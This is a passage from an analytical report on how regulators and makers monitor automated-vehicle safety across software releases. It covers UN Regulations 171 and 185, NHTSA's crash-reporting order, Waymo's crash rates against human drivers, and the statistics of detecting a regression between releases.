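This duty also covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the last five seconds before the collision. Without that window, it would not cover a crash in which the system switched off two seconds before impact or the driver took over at the last moment. The definition of a safety-critical occurrence already requires the system to be on at the time of the collision. Read strictly, that would leave the five-second rule with no effect, so the sensible reading is that the rule widens the definition.

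The maker then investigates whether the crash was related to the system and tells the authority what it found. If the system was probably one of the causes, the maker must also report any design changes it plans to make. When remedial action is required, the authority informs all other approval authorities. An authority that hears of a crash from someone else can ask the maker for information. This matters because a maker may never learn of a low-speed collision that injured a cyclist but triggered no airbag.

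### The yearly report

At least once a year, the maker must send the authority the figures below, with event counts given both as totals and relative to hours or distance.

| What the maker reports | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical occurrences it knows of | More dangerous driving, or better information about crashes |
| Number of equipped vehicles, and distance driven with the system active or passive | More exposure |
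| Times the car responded to an unavailable driver | Less attentive drivers, or a stricter system |
| Times the system switched itself off, split into detected failures, exceeded limits and other causes | More faults, or more use in places where the system does not work |
| Share of active distance with the driver's chosen speed limit above the system's | More speeding, or more misread signs |

None of these figures has a threshold or a link to a claim in a safety case, so they are KPIs rather than SPIs as UL 4600 uses the terms. An authority may withdraw approval from a maker that fails to monitor, but the regulation sets no crash rate at which anyone has to act. The figures on inattentive drivers and on systems that switch themselves off can serve as leading indicators. The figures do not cover near misses, needless braking or missed pedestrians, although the authority and the maker can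 agree on additional data.

The crash counts and the reported distance also cover different system states. A system that is "on" can be active, passive (ready to assist) or inactive (outside its limits or otherwise unable to assist). Crashes count in all three states, but the maker only has to report the distance driven in the first two. If a new release narrowed the conditions in which the system works, so that some passive driving became inactive, the crash rate per reported kilometre would rise even if the cars crashed as often as before.

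### Separating the data when the software changes

If the system underwent "significant changes relevant to the reported information" during the year, the report must distinguish between them. This matters, for example, if a fleet uses three releases in one year.

| Release | Active distance (million km) | Safety-critical occurrences | Rate per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, January to September | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |
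| B, October to mid-November | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| C, mid-November to December | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Whole year | 400 | 50 | 0.125 |

Cars with release B crashed three times as often as cars with release A, though the pooled figure would look like a small improvement if the rate was 0.13 the year before. Chance is a poor explanation, since at release A's rate the probability of 15 or more crashes in 50 million kilometres is less than 1 in 4,000. Bad weather in October might explain some of the rise, and the maker would have to check this against other years or cars that still ran release A.

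Separate figures would reveal the regression in release B, but only after the maker had replaced it. They would help little if a release covered only 5 million kilometres, where the same tripling would mean one or two crashes when the maker expected none or one. The maker also has to separate the figures only if the change was "significant", a word missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A maker that considered release B a minor update could pool its data in good faith, because it would not yet know about the regression when it classified the update.

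Section 10 makes the separation possible. The maker must give the approved software an identifier, the R171SWIN, and either store it on the vehicle or declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approval. It must also comply with Regulation No. 156 on managing software updates. After a crash, the maker can establish which approved software the car was running. But the identifier represents only the software relevant to approval, so two releases that count as the same for approval might share one. The maker would therefore also need its own release numbers in the crash data to produce the table above.

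The authority also reviews changes in advance. Under section 11, the maker must notify it of every modification of the vehicle type, including changes to the system's characteristics and design. The authority can extend the approval, ask for more tests first, or require a new approval. If a change is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects, it can simply revise the documents. These decisions rely on a prediction about the new software, and section 11 does not require the maker to report field data later showing whether the prediction was right.

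### Regulation 185 and its global twin

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted identical rules for automated driving systems in two votes (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One vote created Regulation 185 under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. Once one of these countries approves a vehicle, its maker can sell it in the others without further checks. The other vote created Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

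GTR 26 binds vehicle makers only once a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to begin that process for all or part of the text, but can decline if it explains why in writing. China bases its national rules, GB 44721:2026, on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

Regulation 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notification dated 30 July 2026. The secretary of the working party behind the rules also told AFP, The Straits Times' news agency, that the regulation would take effect in January 2027. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in roughly a month, but only the objection period began then, a month after the vote.

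Regulation 185 relies more on monitoring than most vehicle rules do. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the texts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the forum's papers, records this explanation on its page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach is reasonable given the limits of testing, but it means the tests would not make up for weak monitoring.

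Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the main duties in the draft of January 2026. The safety management system must cover development, production, deployment and monitoring after deployment, and is subject to audit. The maker must submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and the maker must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences.

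Regulation 185 has two classes of reportable occurrence, whereas Regulation 171 requires individual reports only of safety-critical ones. One of the reporting criteria is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during an impact. A car that hits a wall at 30 km/h and stops has a delta-V of about 30 km/h. Delta-V is easy to measure and reflects harm to occupants well, but it reflects harm to people outside the vehicle very little. If a 12-tonne automated bus hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 30 km/h, the bus slows by only about 0.2 km/h. A delta-V threshold therefore needs a separate injury criterion, like the one in Regulation 171.

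Much of the detail on thresholds is in a guidance document that accompanies the two regulations and creates no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the May 2026 draft includes reporting templates and threshold definitions for critical occurrences, and the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. In that case, Regulation 185 would apply for more than a month before there is agreed guidance on how to count the events that makers must report.

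Changes to the draft show how much the maker will decide for itself. A proposal from the end of May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), states that makers analyse every occurrence after deployment but need not find a corrective action each time, nor carry out every action they identify before they close an occurrence. This is partly reasonable, since a driverless car hit from behind at a red light may need no software repair. But a maker could close many occurrences one by one, each for a good reason, and miss the pattern that connects them. Other edits, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, deleted references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for hazard exposure. Those phrases seem to describe a system that is getting worse without any single dramatic failure, a decline that comparing releases should detect.

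### Software updates and trained models

The treatment of software changes under the new rules is partly unsettled. A May 2026 list of future work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes "system updates and thresholds" and how to implement in-service monitoring in practice.

In October, the Netherlands proposed that makers run an AI management system, an organisational layer on top of their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. As GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes the proposal, the system would cover training data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring in operation, and authorities would not need to re-approve model updates. A maker that retrains its models often would welcome this, because it could ship a fix in days. But the authority could no longer examine a new model before release, so it would rely even more on the maker's field data to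 detect a regression.

Japan raised a related concern that month about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the concern is that such models make it hard to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. A maker that must investigate whether its system caused a crash would then often know what the vehicle did but not why. This makes comparing releases more important, because running the old and new models on the same recording at least shows whether the update changed the behaviour.

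### The October 2026 proposals

By the time the drafting group met in Sydney in October 2026, it was already planning a second phase of the rules. The European Commission brought a list of candidate amendments on safety management and reporting. Among other things, it wants the following:

- objective, measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence
- delta-V thresholds for every category of vehicle the rules cover
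- leading safety performance indicators
- an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet
- explicit feedback from monitoring results to corrective action and to a review of the approval

The last item would matter most for a bad release, because even if a maker reports a rising crash rate on time and in full, the report changes nothing unless someone then has to reconsider the approval.

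#### The case for leading indicators

The Commission supported its case for leading indicators with a test on data from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people's driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the dataset contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The test covered indicators based on distance and on time, including distance headway (the gap to the vehicle in front) and time to collision (how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction). These two indicators can give different warnings about the same situation. For example, a car five metres behind a lorry and travelling at the same speed has a dangerously short headway, but its time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing.

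The Commission measured how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving, using the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of crashes that the indicator flags against the share of normal driving that it flags by mistake. The area beneath it has a simple meaning. If one picks a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random, the AUC is the probability that the indicator rates the crash as more dangerous. For an indicator *x* where low values mean danger, ignoring ties,

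$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(x_{\text{crash}}<x_{\text{normal}})$$

A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, so they would rank about 88 and 83 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

These are good results, but crashes are far rarer on the road than in a comparison of pairs. An AUC of 0.883 is compatible with a threshold that flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash. Out of a million stretches, the indicator would then flag 8 of the 10 that end in a crash and about 200,000 that don't, which is more than any safety team could investigate.

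Headway is more promising as a rate. If cars spend 20% of their time below the threshold with one release and 25% with the next, data from a large fleet could reveal the change within days, long before there were enough crashes to compare. The AUC does not show whether crashes would also rise by a quarter. The SHRP2 data also come from human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster might follow more closely without added danger. Headway only concerns the vehicle in front, so a car that keeps a generous gap might still fail to detect a child at dusk. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to data from the field.

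#### The British list of unclear terms

The United Kingdom reviewed Regulation 185 and GTR 26 and listed what needs correcting. According to the same GlobalAutoRegs summary, the definition of "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, and the text never defines "area of operation". Some quantities have no units or method of calculation. The reporting templates lack rows and classify areas of damage in conflicting ways. It is also unclear how the thresholds for reportable occurrences relate to the text's "systemic" categories, or whether the delta-V criterion suits the lightest vehicles.

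Some of these are drafting errors that the forum can fix quickly, but they affect monitoring. Two makers that interpret "critical occurrence" differently will report different rates for identical fleets. If one maker changes its interpretation between two reports, its rate will change even if the vehicles don't, and an authority could easily mistake that for the effect of a new release. In a second paper, the United Kingdom found requirements with no matching assessment provision, so an authority may know what a maker has to do but not how to check that the maker has done it.

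### How regulators could set thresholds

The UN proposals call for leading indicators and measurable criteria but do not specify where the limits should be. Perren, Reed and colleagues at TRL, a British transport research organisation, worked through this problem for Britain's Department for Transport in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022).

Perren and colleagues showed why a regulator cannot just set a limit on deaths. Human drivers on British urban roads are involved in about 4.84 deaths per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 612 million miles without a death, which would take 100 vehicles almost 35 years at 20 miles per hour, day and night. Makers update their software far more often than that. Perren and colleagues concluded that even collisions of all kinds would probably be too rare to compare one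 update with the next. They still recommend counting collisions, partly because it takes much less driving to show that a vehicle is clearly worse than human drivers.

#### Testing whether a leading indicator predicts harm

Perren and colleagues suggest checking whether a leading indicator predicts harm by examining what happened each time it crossed its threshold. In their example, 10% of the triggers are collisions, 60% are situations of clear risk such as near-collisions, and 30% are false alarms. The indicator therefore captures seven times as many relevant events as collisions alone. A second indicator also has 10% collisions, but the other 90% are false alarms, so it adds nothing to a count of collisions. The same test applies to the threshold, since a stricter or looser limit changes these proportions.

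The factor of seven is a little generous because it gives a near-collision the same weight as a collision. That is justified only if near-collisions rise and fall with collisions, and Perren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can establish this for automated vehicles before they are in use. The method also requires people to review the triggers and judge which were risky. The method is still a useful first filter because it would quickly eliminate an indicator like the second one.

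#### Who chooses the limit

Perren and colleagues describe two ways to set a threshold and a compromise between them.

The maker can choose the limit to suit its own vehicle and operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work. A shuttle moving at walking pace in a pedestrian area will often have someone a second away from its bumper, which would be alarming on a dual carriageway. A limit tailored to the shuttle detects unusual behaviour well, but if every maker sets its own limits, the regulator cannot compare or combine their results.

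Alternatively, the regulator can set one limit for all similar vehicles. It would define reference ODDs, and each maker would use the closest match. This allows comparison, but a small difference between two places, such as a school beside the route, may change the risk greatly. Nobody yet understands these effects well enough to draw up good reference ODDs.

The compromise is to start with the makers' thresholds and move to common ones as data accumulate. This also seems the most practical choice for Regulation 185, because regulators have so little experience. Makers would have to keep enough raw data to recalculate their old figures with the new thresholds.

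The regulator has to accept or reject the risk that comes with a limit, no matter who sets it, and Perren and colleagues want the regulator to see detailed evidence for the value chosen. Their thresholds mostly define what counts as a single event, for example a time to collision below some number of seconds. To judge a release, a regulator would also need a limit on how often such events may happen.

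#### Counting fairly

That second limit depends on how exposure is measured. For red-light violations, the measure could be the number of signal-controlled junctions crossed. Perren and colleagues want the regulator to specify the measure, since a maker could otherwise choose one that favours its own ODD.

They also call for some indicators to be calculated both as a number of events and as a share of driving time. If a vehicle comes too close to someone once during a trip, the count is one whether that lasts for 1% of the trip or 20%.

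For a first monitoring scheme, they recommend tracking closeness to other road users, disengagements from automated mode, harsh movements and breaches of traffic rules. They leave out correct object detection, which is on their ideal list, because missed objects are hard to count.

Makers would then break the results down by type of event, who else was involved, weather and light, road layout, manoeuvre and cause. This would help to show whether a vehicle that is safer overall has become more dangerous for pedestrians, an outcome the British Law Commissions specifically want to prevent. The categories do not include the software release. Perren and colleagues expect each assessment to cover roughly 6 to 12 months, long enough for a fleet to receive several releases. A regulator that adopted the scheme would therefore have to add the release to the list, or the results would combine different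 releases, as they do in Regulation 171's yearly report.

Unlike Regulation 171, the scheme would have the regulator compare each maker's results with human driving and with that maker's own past performance. Only that maker would receive the comparisons, while the public would get combined statistics for all automated vehicles. Passengers could therefore read that automated vehicles had become safer over the year, with no way to find out that those in their own city had become less safe.

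## Waymo's crash record: how much driving a comparison needs

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It publishes how far they drive in each city, although the federal crash-reporting rules do not require this. Outsiders can combine these mileages with the crash reports that Waymo must file to calculate a crash rate. The record is large enough to show that the cars crash much less often than human drivers. It is much harder to tell whether one software release is more dangerous than the one before, because each release accounts for only a small part of the driving.

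### Waymo against human drivers

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation supported by car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The data run from July 2021 to December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In that time, the cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, who drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years (Smart Cities Dive).

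Most of the work went into deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report scrapes that few people would mention to the police, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted a crash with an airbag deployment, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies. Such judgements can be wrong, but if they had missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human one.

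Waymo publishes newer figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in the same four cities and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The 95% figure is the most impressive but is based on the least data, about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

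The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because a national estimate suggests that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Without the adjustment, that number would be about 510. Some adjustment is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that it cannot easily quantify the uncertainty in the national estimate.

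The comparison also depends on whether the human benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi fleet's crash rate is of the second kind, because it includes every crash involving one of its cars. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

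#### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that human drivers are far too low a standard because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Both points are fair. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with human-driven vehicles from 2018 to 2021. These have better safety equipment than the average car, so the comparison sets a higher standard for the vehicle, but not for the driver. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

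Another objection is that Waymo's cars often travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to injure, but there is good evidence that this explains little of the difference. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes.

Results for a single city depend heavily on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, whereas Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the lower figure. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% above human drivers', but the sample was small.

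Before insurers rate automated miles differently from human ones, their association NAMIC wants credible data on how often claims arise, how severe they are, what caused them and what repairs cost, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

None of these objections seems strong enough to overturn the main finding. But a comparison with human drivers is a poor way to detect a bad release, because it can stay favorable even when the cars become less safe. If a new release raised Waymo's injury crash rate by 60%, from 0.67 to 1.07 per million miles, the cars would still have 72% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

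### The US crash-reporting order

The crash data come from an order that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, first issued in 2021. NHTSA issued the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts three years from its issue. It applies to companies that NHTSA names and to crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before the crash.

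For a vehicle that drives itself, the company has five days to report a crash after learning that any of the following happened:

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing

The company must report a less serious crash by the middle of the next month if it expects more than $1,000 of property damage. It must also report crashes with less damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something, so the main exemption is for minor damage when somebody else hits the company's vehicle.

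Before June 2025, companies also had to report those bumps, so a fall in total reports after that date could reflect the new threshold instead of safer driving. The change affects the count of injury crashes less, but could still lower it. Suppose another driver bumps a stationary Waymo car, a passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital, and the damage is under $1,000. Read strictly, the order no longer requires a report, although Waymo describes every crash with an alleged injury as reportable. The gap is probably small, because Waymo's sensors are expensive and even a light impact can cause more than $1,000 in damage. It is still worth watching because front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

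#### The missing mileage

IIHS's main criticism is that the order requires crash reports but no mileage. Its researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, another driverless taxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the company's vehicles had driven. They could calculate Waymo's rate only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

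Teoh and colleagues also call their method unsustainable because people have to read every crash description. Their final set had 736 crashes from three and a half years. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems.

In April 2026, IIHS asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports and align the data more closely with other crash records. NHTSA declined in May. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. It also refused to require reports of near misses because they would mean extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

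NHTSA's position makes sense for a defect that an engineer can recognise from one crash description. It makes less sense for a regression that makes ordinary crashes 30% more frequent, because no single report would look unusual. Collecting mileage is also feasible. MITRE (2025), a research organisation, pooled mileage records from several car makers to study driver assistance, and its results agreed with earlier research even though the makers collected the data in different ways.

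#### Software versions

The report form has a field for the "automation feature version", which can give NHTSA some information about the software. But the order describes this as a trade name or other designator, which may be much less precise than a release number. Companies may also claim that the version is confidential, in which case it is redacted in the public data, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains.

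Outsiders cannot compare crash rates between releases from the published data, because Waymo publishes mileage by location, not by software release. Even a complete list of versions would give only the number of crashes for each release. Outsiders can at best compare periods, which may each contain several releases.

Waymo pools the data from its releases because splitting the miles by release would make the statistics weaker. It says that it evaluates each new release against acceptance criteria before putting it on the road, and that it uses the crash data to check that process afterwards. The statistical argument is correct, and it applies to Waymo's own engineers as well as to outsiders.

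### What chance does to a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, so 64 crashes in 50 million miles is 1.28 per million. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the same cars driving the same distance again would not have exactly 64 crashes. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. If events occur independently at a true rate of *λ* per million miles, the probability of exactly *k* events in *n* million miles is

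$$P(k)=\frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}$$

For 64 crashes, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49 to 82. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study could plausibly be between 0.99 and 1.63 crashes per million miles, or 60% to 76% below the human rate. That range accounts for chance, but not for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles. Waymo calculated that beyond about 100 million human miles in such a comparison, more human driving barely narrows the interval.

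The model assumes that crashes are independent, but a shared software fault can cause them to cluster. If a fault in one release makes many cars crash at the same flooded junction on the same evening, the formula understates the uncertainty.

#### The rule of three

A fleet with no crashes of some type does not have a true rate of zero. With *k* = 0, the formula reduces to $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero events, set this probability to 5%:

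$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Zero events in *n* miles therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* events per mile. Perren and colleagues' figure of about 612 million miles without a death comes from roughly the same calculation.

Waymo's figures for serious-injury crashes show why mileage matters. Its cars had none in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so Waymo lists a 100% reduction for both. In Los Angeles they drove 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper bound on their crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, and the upper bound is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22. At that benchmark rate, human drivers would average about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance and would have none about 15% of the time. The Atlanta record is encouraging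 but does not yet show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there.

### Comparing two releases

Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes in 20 million miles with its old release and 16 in 5 million miles with the new one. The rate has risen from 2.0 to 3.2 per million miles, or by 60%. To find out how easily chance could produce this, take the 56 crashes together. The new release drove 5 of the 25 million miles, so if nothing has changed, each crash had a probability of 0.2 of happening with the new release. The expected number is 11.2, and the probability of 16 or more is

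$$P(X\ge 16)=\sum_{k=16}^{56}\binom{56}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{56-k}\approx 0.08$$

A split at least this bad would occur about 8% of the time without any regression, so the rise is not statistically significant at the common 5% level.

The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 16% fall to almost a tripling, so this result does not show that the new release is as safe as the old one. Nor does it mean that there is an 8% chance that it is. A maker that read "not significant" as "safe" would leave people exposed to a release that is more likely worse than better. The maker could reasonably slow the rollout and look for a cause, since a false alarm would cause some delay but a missed regression may kill people.

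More driving would help, but the result would often come too late. The table shows roughly how many miles the new release must drive for an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the 5% significance level, assuming the old release drives four times as far, as in the example.

| Event | Old rate per million miles | To detect a 60% rise | To detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious-injury crash, at Waymo's rate | 0.011 | 2.4 billion miles | 19 billion miles |
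| Injury crash, at Waymo's rate | 0.67 | 39 million miles | 310 million miles |
| Crash in the example | 2 | 13 million miles | 104 million miles |
| Invented precursor, such as hard braking | 200 | 130,000 miles | 1 million miles |

Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. If a fifth of the cars ran a new software release, detecting a 60% rise in injury crashes would take almost a year at that pace, and detecting a 20% rise would take more than seven years.

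Few releases stay in service that long. Suppose Waymo moved its whole fleet to a new release every two weeks. Each release would drive about 8 million miles and have about five injury crashes, or eight if it were 60% worse. But a release no worse than its predecessors would have eight or more about one time in six. Serious injuries would be even less informative, since a release ten times as dangerous would still have about a 42% chance of completing its two weeks without one. If a fleet updates often, crash data alone may therefore never be enough to tell whether a particular update made it more dangerous, because each release is replaced too soon. Safer driving makes this harder, because fewer crashes leave less data to compare.

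### What leading indicators must predict

The last row of the table shows why leading indicators are useful. If hard braking occurs 200 times per million miles, the new release produces about 1,000 hard-braking events in 5 million miles, and even a 10% rise is easy to distinguish from chance. Some dangerous behaviour, such as driving past a stopped school bus, may also rarely lead to a crash, so the maker has to count the behaviour itself.

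A rise in hard braking is a reason for concern only if crashes rise with it. The relation is

$$\text{crash rate}=\text{precursor rate}\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{precursor})+\text{rate of crashes without the precursor}$$

An update can change any of the three quantities on the right. Suppose a new release brakes harder and earlier for pedestrians. Hard braking rises by 10%, but each event is now half as likely to end in a crash. The indicator would raise an alarm even though these crashes fall by 45%. If a release instead fails to detect some pedestrians, there is less hard braking but there are more crashes without that precursor.

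The maker therefore has to show that when the indicator rises from one release to the next, crashes tend to rise as well. The headway study on American drivers did not test this. A maker could test it by checking whether, across many past releases, those with more precursor events also had more crashes. Each release would have few crashes, but together they might be enough. Waymo's total of about 183 injury crashes is usable if the relation is strong. The relation could also stop holding when the maker redesigns the driving system, so the maker would have to keep checking it.

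NHTSA may eventually have to choose such indicators. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to assess automated driving, which would identify metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. For now, NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not collect data on near misses that outsiders could use to test the indicators.

### Checking often and checking many things

A monitoring team checks the numbers every week, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. With a 5% test on accumulating data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced checks and 19% after ten. If the team kept checking forever, it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

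Tracking many indicators creates the same problem. If a team tracks 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Breaking each indicator down by ten types of situation gives 200 comparisons and about ten false alarms per release. Engineers who keep investigating false alarms will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

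The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of indicators, so that each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it also makes real regressions harder to detect. A maker can lessen this problem by naming in advance a few indicators that would be grounds for stopping a release. An unexpected rise in any other indicator would then be a reason to test it on the next batch of data, separate from the data that showed the rise.

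Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated looks. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose both releases from the example are on the road at the same time, and the new one drives a fifth of the miles. If nothing has changed, each crash involves the new release with probability 0.2. If the new release is 60% worse, that probability is 2/7, or about 0.286. The score starts at 1, and the team updates it after every crash:

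- If the crash involved the new release, multiply the score by 0.286/0.2, or 1.43.
- If it involved the old release, multiply the score by 0.714/0.8, or 0.89.

The team raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the average score over many imagined repetitions stays at 1, because the increases and decreases balance. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, even if the team checks the score after every crash for years.

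After 16 crashes with the new release and 40 with the old one, the score is 3.2, which means the evidence favours a 60% rise over no change by about three to one. That is suggestive but far below the 20 needed to raise the alarm. If the new release really is 60% worse, reaching 20 would take roughly 140 crashes on average. The team can also set a lower limit at which it stops the test and dismisses the suspicion. With a limit of 0.2, it will miss a true 60% rise at most 20% of the time.

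To use the test, the team must decide in advance how large a regression it wants to detect, and must know what share of the miles each release drives. The test lets a team stop early when a release is disastrous, which is when stopping early matters most, but detecting a modest regression still takes many crashes.

### When the driving changes

A rise in the crash rate can be statistically convincing even when the software did not cause it. Suppose the fleet in the example drives in quiet suburbs and a dense city centre, and both releases have the same crash rate in each place. If the maker expanded its service in the city centre around the time of the update, the fleet's overall crash rate could still rise.

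| Area | Old release | New release | Rate per million miles, both releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 12 crashes in 15 million miles | 2 crashes in 2.5 million miles | 0.8 |
| City centre | 28 crashes in 5 million miles | 14 crashes in 2.5 million miles | 5.6 |
| All driving | 40 crashes in 20 million miles | 16 crashes in 5 million miles | 2.0 old, 3.2 new |

The entire 60% rise comes from the city centre's share of driving increasing from 25% to 50%. Conversely, if a maker opens its service to freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, the overall rate may fall even though a new release gets worse on both kinds of road.

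To compare the releases fairly, the maker can calculate the rates separately for each area, or calculate what the new release's overall rate would be if it had driven the old release's mix of areas. In the table, that rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 5.6 = 2.0, the same as the old release's.

Differences of this size exist between real cities. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet of human drivers that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco would more than triple its rate without driving any worse. Waymo's own rates vary much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but its mix of cities changes. Phoenix accounted for 37% of all miles up to March 2026 but only 23% of those driven in the following three months, while Los Angeles's share grew from 23% to 30%. If each city's rate stayed constant, this shift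 would raise the overall injury crash rate by about 4%. That is small next to a 60% regression, but every expansion would shift the rate again, up or down.

Chance and a changing mix of driving both make Waymo's early crash rate hard to compare with its later one. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the fleet's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. The rate for all driving up to June 2026 is 0.67, or 63% higher. But the early rate is based on about three crashes, and a fleet with a true rate of 0.67 would have had three or fewer over that distance about 30% of the time. The human benchmark also rose between the two comparisons, from 2.80 to 3.77, probably because Waymo added cities and refined its method. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the software became more dangerous.

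Adjustments work only for measured differences. Waymo cannot adjust its human benchmark for the time of day, for example, because the human mileage data are annual averages. A maker comparing two of its own releases can adjust for more, because it knows when and where each car drove. It can also avoid most differences by assigning the releases to cars at random, or all of them by replaying the same recordings through both releases.

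## Waymo and stopped school buses: one behaviour across several software releases

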